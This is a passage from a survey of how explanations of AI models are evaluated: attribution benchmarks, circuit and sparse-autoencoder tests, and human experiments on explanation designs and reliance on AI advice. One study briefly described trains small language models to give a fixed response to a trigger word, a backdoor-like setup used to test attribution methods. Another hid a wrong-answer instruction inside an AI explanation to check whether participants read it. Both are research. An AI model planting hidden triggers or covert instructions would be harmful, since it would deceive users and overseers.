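The 119 sources in the scheme's largest group compare explanations with a known answer. In 69 of them, people supplied the answer, for example by marking the part of a picture that shows a bird. These tests measure plausibility, meaning whether the explanation looks right to people, but the model may have relied on something else. The other 50 use synthetic data, where the researchers choose which features determine the right output.

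In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built the models by hand as well. They set the weights of small neural networks so that each follows one known rule, much as a unit test checks one function of a program. One rule makes features cancel out. For example, a normal temperature usually suggests a low medical risk, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. Another rule gives meaning to a value of zero, such as a heart rate of zero.

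The table gives the mean squared error of six attribution methods on five of these networks, where 0 is a perfect score:

| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Interacting features | Meaningful zeros | All features needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Input × gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.094 |
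| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.355 |

No method was best in every case. Input × gradient multiplies a feature's value by the output's sensitivity to it, so a feature with a value of zero always gets a score of zero, however much it matters. The gradient methods also did poorly on cancelling features, because the cancellation switches off the neurons involved and leaves no gradient to measure.

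Lee and colleagues attribute KernelSHAP's errors to its use of a linear model. This can't be the whole explanation, because its linear regression gives exact Shapley values for any model if KernelSHAP evaluates every subset of features. Shapley value sampling estimates the same values and did much better, so at least part of the gap probably comes from how many model calls each method made. The ranking therefore applies only to the settings used, and KernelSHAP might do better with more model calls.

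The benchmark also exposed a bug in Captum, a widely used library of explanation methods. On a network in which some features have no effect on the predicted class, DeepLIFT should have given those features no credit, but it had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong place. Moving the step reduced the error to zero. Such a bug is hard to notice unless the correct attributions are known.

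### When the model ignores the planted feature

A planted answer is correct only if the model uses the planted feature. Handcrafted networks guarantee this, but trained models may learn another way to predict the same output. Suppose a researcher generates loan data in which only income determines who defaults, but postcodes are correlated with income. A model trained on these data may rely partly on postcodes. If it does, a faithful explanation would mention them, and the benchmark would count that as a mistake.

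Lee and colleagues showed how large this effect can be by training networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, 94% to 96% of the attribution from a convolutional network fell on the shape, but this dropped to 50% to 53% when certain shapes usually appeared on certain backgrounds. In the second case the network had learned to use the background, so a faithful attribution method should have produced a lower score.

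Testing explanations only on cases that the model gets right, as some researchers recommend, does not solve the problem, because a model can be right for the wrong reason. In the same experiment, the network averaged 92.5% accuracy on the images where the background indicated the answer and 86.2% on the balanced ones.

The same thing happened with text. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared, and one version did so more reliably. The method of removing one word at a time and measuring the effect scored a perfect 1.00 on the more reliable version but only 0.08 on the other. Three of the other four methods also scored far lower on the less reliable version, while integrated gradients scored about zero on both. The five methods ranked in the same order on both versions, so such a benchmark may still rank methods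 correctly even when its scores mean little.

### Predicting the behaviour of a game-playing agent

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) run the model instead of relying on a planted answer. Their benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, uses an open-world computer game in which agents gather materials and make tools. They trained three agents with different rewards. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and one avoids attacking monsters. In each of 41 scenarios, a system must write an answer to a question about an agent, such as why it made a pickaxe instead of a sword.

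The scoring is an automated form of forward simulation, with a language model in place of a person:

1. The language model reads the explanation and writes five predictions about what the agent would do if the situation were different.
2. A program changes the game accordingly and runs the agent.
3. The score is the share of predictions that match what the agent did.

Kim and colleagues' system, FAX, scored 0.46. It breaks a draft explanation into separate claims, tests them on the agent and removes those that fail. The strongest existing approach, a dashboard of standard explanations, scored 0.20. A language model without a structured method scored 0.14, although its answers scored 0.99 for fluency and 0.98 for relevance. A system that reviewed its draft without running the agent scored 0.18, so FAX's improvement seems to come from the tests.

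These results somewhat favour FAX because it checks its drafts in much the same way as the benchmark scores them. The predictions also depend on the explanation, so one with a few simple claims may get easier tests. A score of 0.46 therefore does not mean that 46% of the statements were true.

Kim and colleagues also found a weakness in older tests that use familiar tables of data. A language model may have already learned that people with heavy debts are more likely to default, and can then predict many of a loan model's outputs without using the explanation. General knowledge helps less in the game, because the three agents behave differently in the same world.

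### Benchmarks for circuits

Other benchmarks test explanations of what happens inside a network. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) has two tracks. One track tests methods that look for a circuit, the part of a network that performs a given task. In one task, a sentence states that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave an apple to someone, and the model has to supply "Mary".

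The test keeps the circuit running on the original sentence. Everything outside the circuit receives the values it would have on an altered sentence with a different right answer. The circuit's faithfulness is

f = [ m(circuit) − m(nothing) ] / [ m(whole network) − m(nothing) ]

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the altered one. Suppose m is 4 for the whole network, −4 when every part has altered values, and 2 for the circuit. Then f = (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75.

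The benchmark calculates f for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network, and summarises the curve in two ways. The performance score is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The distance score is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. The two scores can disagree because f can exceed 1. A circuit that leaves out the parts that make the right answer less likely does the task better than the whole network, but it describes the network's behaviour less accurately.

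Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that used this benchmark. These are some of the results on the task with Mary and John:

| Method | Distance, GPT-2 | Distance, Qwen-2.5 | Performance, GPT-2 | Performance, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching, an earlier method | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
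| Selection of connections with stable effects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Isolating path effects | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

Random circuits had distances of 0.75 and 0.72. Averaging several methods gave the best performance scores, and choosing connections whose effects were stable across samples gave the best distances. The method that isolates whole paths did well on GPT-2 and badly on Qwen-2.5, so a result on one model may not carry over to another. The task also matters, since selecting stable connections had a distance of 0.45 on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, compared with 0.09 for edge attribution patching. Only four teams took part across the two tracks, so the competition covered few of the possible methods.

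### Benchmarks for internal features

The other track of MIB tests methods that look for a concept in a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool, rewrite these numbers as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea. Mueller and colleagues found that these features were no better for finding concepts than the network's individual neurons. A supervised method, which learns from examples where to find the concept, performed best.

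*SAEBench* (2025) collects tests for comparing sparse autoencoders. Sparse probing checks whether a few features are enough to identify, for example, a text's language. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two ideas, such as being male and being a doctor, then switches off the features linked to the unwanted idea and measures how much of the confusion disappears. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the features linked to one category and checks that the classifiers for other categories still work.

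In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested benchmarks by running each one five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. An improved version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, gave almost the same score each time, so a difference of 0.008 between two autoencoders is probably real. For one setting of targeted probe perturbation, the average score was 0.094, and differences below 0.083 could be noise.

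Chanin also scored autoencoders repeatedly during training. At one common setting, scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. On synthetic data with known features, autoencoders that had recovered those features better could score worse on spurious correlation removal. Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using both tests.

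The tests' rankings of very different autoencoders were moderately correlated, at 0.44 on average, but the correlation was only 0.08 for close variants of one design. Researchers usually want to compare close variants, and which of these ranked first often depended on the random seed used in training.

The steadiest measure was reconstruction error, which is how far an autoencoder's output differs from the original activations. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found a type of autoencoder that improved its reconstruction without learning the true features. They used synthetic data in which features add up in a simple way, which may not be true of real language models. They therefore treat the benchmark as a minimum requirement, since a design that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to succeed elsewhere.

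### Quantus and OpenXAI

Researchers once had to program most of these metrics themselves, and small differences in the code could change the results. OpenXAI, released in 2022, combined explanation methods, real datasets, trained models and metrics in one package. It includes a generator of synthetic data with known answers, but Lee and colleagues note that these answers are guaranteed only for the most accurate possible model. Quantus, first released the same year, is a library of metrics without datasets. Dembinsky and colleagues count 27 metrics in the 2023 Quantus paper, and *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) puts the number at over 30.

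Quantus remains in use. *Does Explainability Transfer?* used it in August 2026 to compare attribution methods on two types of image classifier, and *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* took its faithfulness metrics from Quantus. OpenXAI still appears in lists of toolkits. Users of a shared library run the same code but still choose the replacement values and other settings. *Does Explainability Transfer?* therefore fixed all these settings in advance, which makes its own comparisons fair but does not make them comparable with those in other papers.

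### Disagreement between metrics

Metrics that are supposed to measure the same quality often rank explanation methods differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a study by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly, and the best method by one metric was often the worst by another. *DocXEval* (2026) compared metrics on models that read documents. Sensitivity-n had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with other faithfulness metrics, but there was no correlation for infidelity or for a metric that checks whether the output changes steadily as features are added. Those two metrics also failed to separate the explanation methods reliably, so their disagreement with the rest may be largely noise.

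Faithfulness metrics would still disagree somewhat without noise. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a faithfulness metric as three choices: which inputs to compare, how to judge each comparison, and how to combine the judgements. It shows that any two of three existing criteria can rank the same explanations differently. A score therefore measures faithfulness only as these choices define it.

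An explanation can agree with a model's outputs and still differ from the correct explanation built into a test. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) cites experiments by Guidotti on methods that explain a complex model with a simpler one. Even when the simpler model closely matched the complex one's outputs, the explanation could leave out relevant features or give them the wrong weight.

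Measures of quality for counterfactual explanations can also conflict. Stefanowski lists several, including how small the change is, how few features it involves and how realistic the resulting case would be. For example, the smallest change that would get a loan approved may produce an applicant who is very unlikely to exist. To deal with such conflicts, his group generates counterfactuals with several methods and discards any that another one beats on some measure and at least matches on the rest. A program then picks the remaining counterfactual that is closest to an ideal score on every measure.

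### Explanations trained to score well

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, argue that ten common faithfulness metrics share a single best explanation. Their proof assumes that some attribution gives the best possible correlation for every collection of feature subsets. For many models no such attribution exists. Suppose a model gives 6 points to anyone who has a job or a guarantor, and 2 points to anyone who owns a home. For an applicant with all three:

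- Removing the guarantor changes nothing, and removing the home costs 2 points, so the home needs the larger attribution.
- Removing the job and the home costs 2 points, and removing the job and the guarantor costs 6, so the guarantor needs the larger attribution.

No set of numbers can satisfy both conditions, so the metrics can still conflict.

Guo and colleagues then trained an amortised explainer, which had the highest overall faithfulness on 12 tasks across the ten metrics. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they used the same ten metrics to select the explanations it was trained on, and the training also rewarded a high correlation. Dembinsky and colleagues warn of the same circularity in counterfactual methods that optimise the measures later used to judge them. Passing a planted-answer test not used in training would be better evidence that the explainer is faithful.

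*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes that anyone who introduces a metric should publish a standard summary, or card, with it. The card would cover what the metric measures, what it assumes, the evidence that it works and how it relates to similar metrics. A card for a deletion test could include warnings that the score depends on how the test replaces missing features, and that the test cannot rank features that matter only in combination.

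## Experiments on explanations designed around how people reason

Automatic scores can measure how well an explanation reflects a model, but not whether it answers the question a person has in mind. Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, reviewed research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on what people expect when they ask for an explanation. His review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), appeared in a journal in 2019 and prompted many attempts to build those expectations into software.

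Miller's main finding is that people ask contrastive questions. "Why did the bank refuse me?" usually means "Why did it refuse me rather than approve me?" or "Why did it refuse me and not my colleague?" Philosophers call the actual event the "fact" and the expected alternative the "foil". *Explainable AI* (2017), an essay that draws on the review, adds that contrastive questions are often easier to answer, because the explainer only needs to know how the two cases differ. If the refused applicant and her colleague have equally low incomes, income cannot explain why only she was refused, even if it has the largest Shapley value.

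People also rarely expect a complete list of causes, and instead select a few, often in a biased way. A statistical generalisation, such as "most applicants like you default", does not satisfy them unless it comes with an underlying cause. Finally, Miller describes explaining as a social act, in which the explainer considers what the listener already seems to believe.

These findings describe how people explain things to each other, not whether software that follows the same pattern helps anyone make better decisions.

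### What short online experiments can show

Most of the experiments below recruited laypeople online and gave them between 8 and 40 short cases, with advice from an AI that was right about 70% of the time. Many asked participants for an answer both before and after the advice, so researchers could see whether it changed their minds and, by checking the correct answer, whether it should have.

Because researchers assign participants to designs at random, these experiments can show that a design changed behaviour, but not that the change would last for months or that loan officers, who have their own expertise and are responsible for the result, would react the same way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on when people follow AI advice. Twenty used novices, and seven used a simulated AI.

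Participants may also pay little attention to explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. In one case, the researchers included a hidden instruction in the explanation to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who received this test and had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. The AI had agreed with their first answer, so they had little reason to read on.

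The advice did change people's answers, and the share that were correct rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the AI's own accuracy of 73%. These figures include a group that saw no explanations, so they do not show that explanations caused the improvement. Final answers given within two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds, perhaps because people spent longer on hard cases.

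### Contrastive and selective explanations

A contrastive explanation compares the AI's choice with an alternative, or foil, but software usually does not know which alternative a person has in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained a second model on people's unaided answers to predict that alternative. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. In one example, Natalie is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates, but the second model predicts that most people would choose resistance training.

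The program then compares how well the two exercises meet each of Natalie's needs:

difference = w × g(person, AI's choice) − w × g(person, predicted human choice)

Here g measures how well an exercise fits a need and w is the weight of that need. Suppose pilates scores 2 points for muscle, 3 for flexibility and 1 for being a group activity, and resistance training scores 3, 0 and 1. The differences are −1, 3 and 0. The explanation therefore includes muscle as a point against pilates and flexibility as a point in its favour, and leaves out the group setting. A language model turns this into prose. The contrast determines which reasons to mention, whereas a one-sided explanation lists everything in favour of pilates.

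The experiment had 628 participants. They answered five questions without AI, 14 with their assigned type of support, and five more without AI to measure what they had learned:

| Support | Correct afterwards, without AI | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a predicted choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | 54% |
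| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 43% | 59% |

People learned significantly more from contrasts with a predicted choice (the foil) than from one-sided explanations, although the gap was less than half a question out of five. The evidence that predicting the foil mattered is weaker, because the advantage over a random foil was only marginally significant. While the AI was available, contrastive explanations neither made decisions more accurate nor reduced overreliance. When the AI was wrong, the foil was an even worse choice, so the contrast made the bad advice look good.

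For a yes-or-no decision, a counterfactual is close to a contrastive explanation, since it describes what would have led to the other outcome. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) gave 288 people eight loan applications with no AI, with AI advice alone, or with one of four styles of explanation. Feature-based explanations did not improve accuracy over the other conditions. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than other styles, but counterfactuals improved overall accuracy and reduced mental effort when the AI was right. People's ratings of clarity are therefore a poor guide to which explanation will help them.

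Some explanation designs may suit some people better than others. Despite its title, Cau and Spano's study measured need for cognition (how much someone enjoys effortful thinking), not mental ability. Participants with high and low scores did not differ significantly in accuracy or mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues also found that need for cognition made no significant difference to how well contrastive explanations worked. However, when the contrast was with a predicted choice, people who scored high on open-minded thinking got 52% right afterwards, compared with 42% for low scorers. Open-minded thinking is also a thinking style, so neither experiment shows how explanations should differ by ability.

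### Shorter explanations and fewer features

If people want only a few causes, a model with fewer features should be easier to use. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021) by asking people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model that used two or eight features and either showed or hid its arithmetic. People predicted the model's output best when it used two features and showed its arithmetic. But seeing the arithmetic made them worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

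Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tried to measure this burden directly. They calculated an "information load" for six kinds of support in planning meals for people with diabetes, and tested each on 18 people. Questions from the AI had the highest load, at 1.97, and did not significantly improve accuracy, while confidence ratings had a load of 0.60 and significantly improved it. However, graphs of past performance had the same low load as confidence ratings but did not significantly improve accuracy, and the paper gives conflicting results for text and visual explanations. The groups were too small to show how much information is too much.

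A well-made explanation can reduce the effort a task requires. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people worked with a program that searches for good settings by trial and error. Rule-based explanations lowered their average rating of mental demand from 64.1 to 59.4 out of 100. Other formats also lowered it, so the number of words or pictures in an explanation may matter less than whether it saves the reader work.

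### Deciding before seeing the advice

People may follow bad advice because they accept it before thinking about the case. Cognitive forcing functions interrupt this habit, for example by making people commit to an answer before the advice appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs in a task about reducing the carbohydrates in a meal. The designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked them less. According to Cau and Spano's summary, people with a high need for cognition generally performed better in that study.

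Later experiments suggest that answering first offers limited protection against wrong advice. In the exercise study, people who had already chosen an exercise followed wrong advice 59% of the time, about as often as everyone else. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an explanation of why someone's own choice is inferior may be persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of choosing first. Chen and colleagues' participants also answered each question before seeing any advice. When the AI was wrong, they abandoned 94 of their 203 initially correct answers before seeing any explanation.

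Forcing designs may differ little in the mental load they impose. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several of them in AI-assisted writing and found no significant difference in mental load, which varied much more between writing tasks. A designer could choose between them mainly by how well they prevent errors, at least for similar writing tasks.

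### Making an answer cheaper to check

Another account of overreliance treats it as a reasonable way to save effort. Checking advice is worthwhile if

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that a check reveals it × cost of the mistake > cost of checking

If the advice is wrong 30% of the time, a check catches 80% of errors, and a mistake costs £1, then a check is worth 24p. Someone who values the time it takes at 30p will skip it, but an explanation that reduces that to 10p makes the check worthwhile. An explanation that is as hard to check as the original problem will not change their decision.

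Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this cost-benefit account with mazes, where a line through the maze can make a proposed exit easy to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that research within this framework found that explanations reduce overreliance when they are easy to understand.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applied a similar idea to checking factual claims. Participants could open the evidence on the same page as the claim, the AI's verdict and its explanation. About two-thirds opened every document, and almost all opened at least one for each claim. With this access, they judged the AI's output successfully whichever explanation they received. They also followed the AI less when they used the evidence, though this may be partly because people who already doubted a verdict had more reason to check it.

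The cost-benefit account also predicts that people will check more carefully when mistakes have worse consequences. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) found otherwise among 52 people who diagnosed a made-up bone disease in computer-generated creatures. One group could earn a £4.50 bonus and read that the disease was life-threatening, while the other could earn £1.50 and read that it was mild. The high-stakes group took longer over each decision but followed wrong advice more often.

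Johnson's AI gave recommendations without explanations, so participants had no easier way to check them. More time may then have made them doubt their own judgement more. The two groups also rated the diagnoses as equally important, so the stakes may not have felt very different to them. The result is a reason not to rely on motivation alone, but the study did not test whether a checkable explanation would have helped.

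### Evidence for and against each option

Miller later criticised the usual design of AI advice, in which a program recommends an answer and defends it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with his alternative, evaluative AI, which presents evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to the person. For example, a program might show a loan officer that an applicant's steady job suggests repayment and their high debt suggests default, without recommending whether to approve the loan. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026), Yin, Miller and colleagues propose using formal models of argument to organise such evidence.

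*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested this approach with 290 people. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Each participant worked without AI, with evidence but no recommendation, or with one of three designs that included a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who explored the evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received only a recommendation.

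The same accuracy can conceal different kinds of error. Benk and Miller separated people's ability to tell the cases apart, d′, from the amount of evidence they required before saying yes, c:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½ [ Z(H) + Z(F) ]

H is the share of real themes that a person accepts, F is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who accepts 70% of real themes and 10% of false ones has a d′ of 1.81 and a c of 0.38. Someone who accepts 90% and 30% has the same d′ but a c of −0.38. If half of the themes are real, both people are right 80% of the time, but the second accepts three times as many false themes.

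Recommendations lowered the threshold c by 0.19 compared with having no AI, and adding an explanation lowered it by 0.34. With evidence alone, it fell by 0.09, which was not significant. Benk and Miller conclude that evidence without a recommendation preserves people's own standards.

The case for evaluative AI is weaker than this suggests. The estimated threshold without AI was 1.16, which is very strict. Recommendations therefore made people less reluctant to say yes without making them lenient. This shift would be harmful if false accusations were the main danger, but useful if missed cases were. The gap between evidence alone and a bare recommendation is also small compared with the uncertainty of the estimates.

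Presenting both sides may help more when the AI also gives a verdict that could be wrong. Buçinca and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong verdicts when they saw reasons why a claim might be true and why it might be false. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* warns that weighing evidence takes more effort and that people may prefer the ease of a recommendation.

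### Explanation as conversation

Language models make it possible to act on Miller's view that explaining is a conversation. In a typical system, the user asks a question in plain words and the language model chooses a suitable tool, such as SHAP for "Which facts mattered most?" or a counterfactual search for "What would have changed the result?" The tool then computes the answer from the model being explained. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes a system in which a fixed template displays the tool's results. The language model never receives them, so it cannot misreport them.

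He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, compared conversation with a dashboard, a screen on which users pick explanations from a menu. In all, 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was 70% accurate:

| Interface | Final accuracy | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
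| Advice without explanations | 62% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 29% | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 23% | 52 |
| Scripted chat about the user's own reasons | 64% | 26% | 45 |
| Chat with a language model | 63% | 11% | 62 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Explanations made people more willing to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. With scripted chat, for example, people who had started with a wrong answer accepted correct advice 60% of the time, compared with 35% without explanations. People using the language model took the most time and were least able to resist bad advice. He et al. suspect that fluent answers make users feel they understand more than they do.

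According to the abstract, chat improved users' understanding, but the planned test showed no significant advantage over the dashboard. People who used the language model were significantly worse at naming the features that most influenced the AI. The researchers added this group after registering their plan for the other four, so its results need to be replicated.

A smaller experiment also found no benefit from chat. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, asked 42 people to predict bicycle rentals using an explainable boosting machine deliberately trained on too little data. Half could ask a language model about the explanations, and the rest had a fixed list of questions and answers. Participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model, but accuracy did not differ between the two groups.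 Everyone saw the model's curves, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the curves from that of common sense about the weather.

Conversation may be more useful for correcting misunderstandings. Someone told that debt counted against an applicant might conclude that paying some of it off would raise the applicant's score, but a feature attribution does not show how the score would respond. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) found in interviews with nine people that participants often filled such gaps with their own assumptions. Giving them the right explanation through a dashboard or an ordinary chatbot did not reliably help, because they still didn't know what was wrong with their first reading.

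Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it cannot, the chatbot says why and then provides one that can. They tested it on 316 people with two kinds of explanation, SHAP values and curves that show how a score changes as one feature varies. The figures are the share of unanswerable questions for which participants correctly chose "cannot tell from this explanation", after the chatbot was no longer available:

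| Support beforehand | SHAP values | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation with a short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that only states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also provides a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The full chatbot also improved participants' answers to questions that the explanation could settle, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything. Extra time cannot explain the whole gain, because both chatbot groups took about 16 minutes and the group with the full version did better. The experiment did not include an ordinary chatbot, so the nine interviews are still the only evidence for adding the warning rather than just supplying another explanation.

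Users may also misread what a language model writes about its own reasoning. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) asked 80 people which parts of such texts had influenced other parts. They got 29% right on average, just above chance, and nobody reached 50%. A system that takes its answers from separate tools avoids this problem, but users still have to interpret what the tools produce.

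Professionals may want both a chatbot and a dashboard. Barbu and colleagues gave five people with healthcare backgrounds one of each for the same heart-disease model, and the participants did not clearly prefer either. The three who gave interviews recommended combining them.

### Training heatmaps to match what people mark

The designs above change what an explanation contains or how people receive it. Another approach changes the explanation until it agrees with human judgement. People mark the part of each picture that should matter, such as the bird or the diseased tissue, and developers add a penalty to the training:

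loss = prediction error + λ × heatmap weight outside the marked region

A larger λ pushes the heatmap to match the marks more closely. One objection is that this makes explanations more plausible without making them more faithful. How far this objection applies depends on what the developers train.

The objection is decisive if researchers train only an amortised explainer and leave the classifier unchanged. Suppose a classifier detects pneumonia by using a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. An explainer trained to match radiologists' marks will learn to highlight the lungs, while the classifier continues to use the label. Its heatmaps would look better than accurate ones and hide a dangerous fault.

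Training the classifier itself can help, since it can reduce the penalty by no longer using the label. But the classifier can also reduce the penalty while still relying on the label. Many heatmaps measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. If the classifier registers the label only as present or absent, a tiny change has no effect and the heatmap is blank there, even though removing the whole label would reverse the diagnosis.

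The clothing experiment by Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, described in the introduction, largely supports the objection, because the classifiers' heatmaps improved much more than their resistance to misleading cues. Agreement with the human marks cannot be evidence of success, because the training directly rewards that agreement. A better test is to change the suspected cue and see whether the output changes. For the X-ray classifier, developers could cover the label or swap it with one from another hospital. Human marks can also be incomplete. If a classifier finds a real sign of disease that radiologists overlook, training it to match their marks could teach it to ignore that sign.

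## Experiments on whether better-scoring explanations are better understood

Researchers who rank explanation methods by faithfulness usually assume that more faithful explanations help people understand the model better. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) calls it a common mistake to treat a test of faithfulness as a test of usefulness. The assumption is plausible because an explanation that misdescribes the model should mislead its readers, but small errors may not matter. If the correct attribution for the refused applicant is 25 points for income and 15 for debt, an explanation that gives 24 and 16 is less faithful but leads her to the same conclusion. A perfectly faithful explanation may also be too hard to use.

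### Four levels of correctness

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested the assumption by varying only how correct an explanation was. They asked 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree to predict how an AI would classify curves. Each curve was a random walk, a line that wanders up and down by chance, with a peak or valley added across 30 of its 200 points. An added peak put the curve in Class A, and an added valley put it in Class B. The random walk had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so participants needed a heatmap to find the added one. The heatmap showed only where to look, so they had to work out for themselves what mattered there.

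The researchers set the rule themselves instead of using a real model, so they knew the correct explanation exactly. They made it less correct by sliding the heatmap sideways. At 85% overlap with the true region, the heatmap was four or five points off, and at 55% it was 13 or 14 points off. Each participant saw only one level of correctness. They made 20 practice predictions, with the AI's answer shown after each, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

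| Overlap with the true region | Correct predictions | Difference from full overlap, in points (95% interval) | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | – | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | −6.6 (−14.8 to 1.7) | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive because the interval included no loss as well as a loss of almost 15 percentage points. Between 70% and 55%, accuracy fell by 1.9 points, and the researchers could rule out a loss of 10 points or more.

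Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold between 100% and 70% overlap. A steady decline would fit the data about as well, because the first two reductions in overlap lowered accuracy by similar amounts, 6.6 and 8.1 points. At 70% overlap, people were only 4.4 points above guessing, so accuracy may have levelled off because it could barely fall further without dropping below chance.

Participants were also split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. When heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct explanations therefore reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly. Some participants may never have understood what the heatmap was for. When asked what pattern the AI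 used, 23 people across the four groups described only the highlighted areas and not the curve.

### Good predictions, wrong rule

Forward simulation is a common test of understanding, but people can pass it even if they can't describe the model. Of the 23 people who predicted well from fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the right rule, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. At 85% overlap, 17 people named the right rule, but only eight of them got at least 16 predictions right. Some participants may have struggled to describe a shape, and the researchers had to interpret very short answers. Others may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the rule. A loan officer who did the same could predict most refusals and still give applicants the wrong reason.

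People's ratings were a poor guide to their performance. The correlations between ratings and accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 with fully correct heatmaps, but most were close to zero in the other groups. Participants at the two lowest levels made predictions that were barely better than guesses, yet about 40% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at the highest level. Satisfaction surveys may therefore be least informative when the explanations are bad.

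### Do methods with better scores help people more?

Earlier studies tested whether existing explanation methods with better automatic scores also helped people more. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues had people study heatmaps and then predict a classifier's output on new pictures. Deletion scores poorly predicted how much a method helped across three image tasks. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the relationship was negative on two of the tasks, telling huskies from wolves and identifying leaves. On the third, which used varied photographs from ImageNet, no method beat the baseline.

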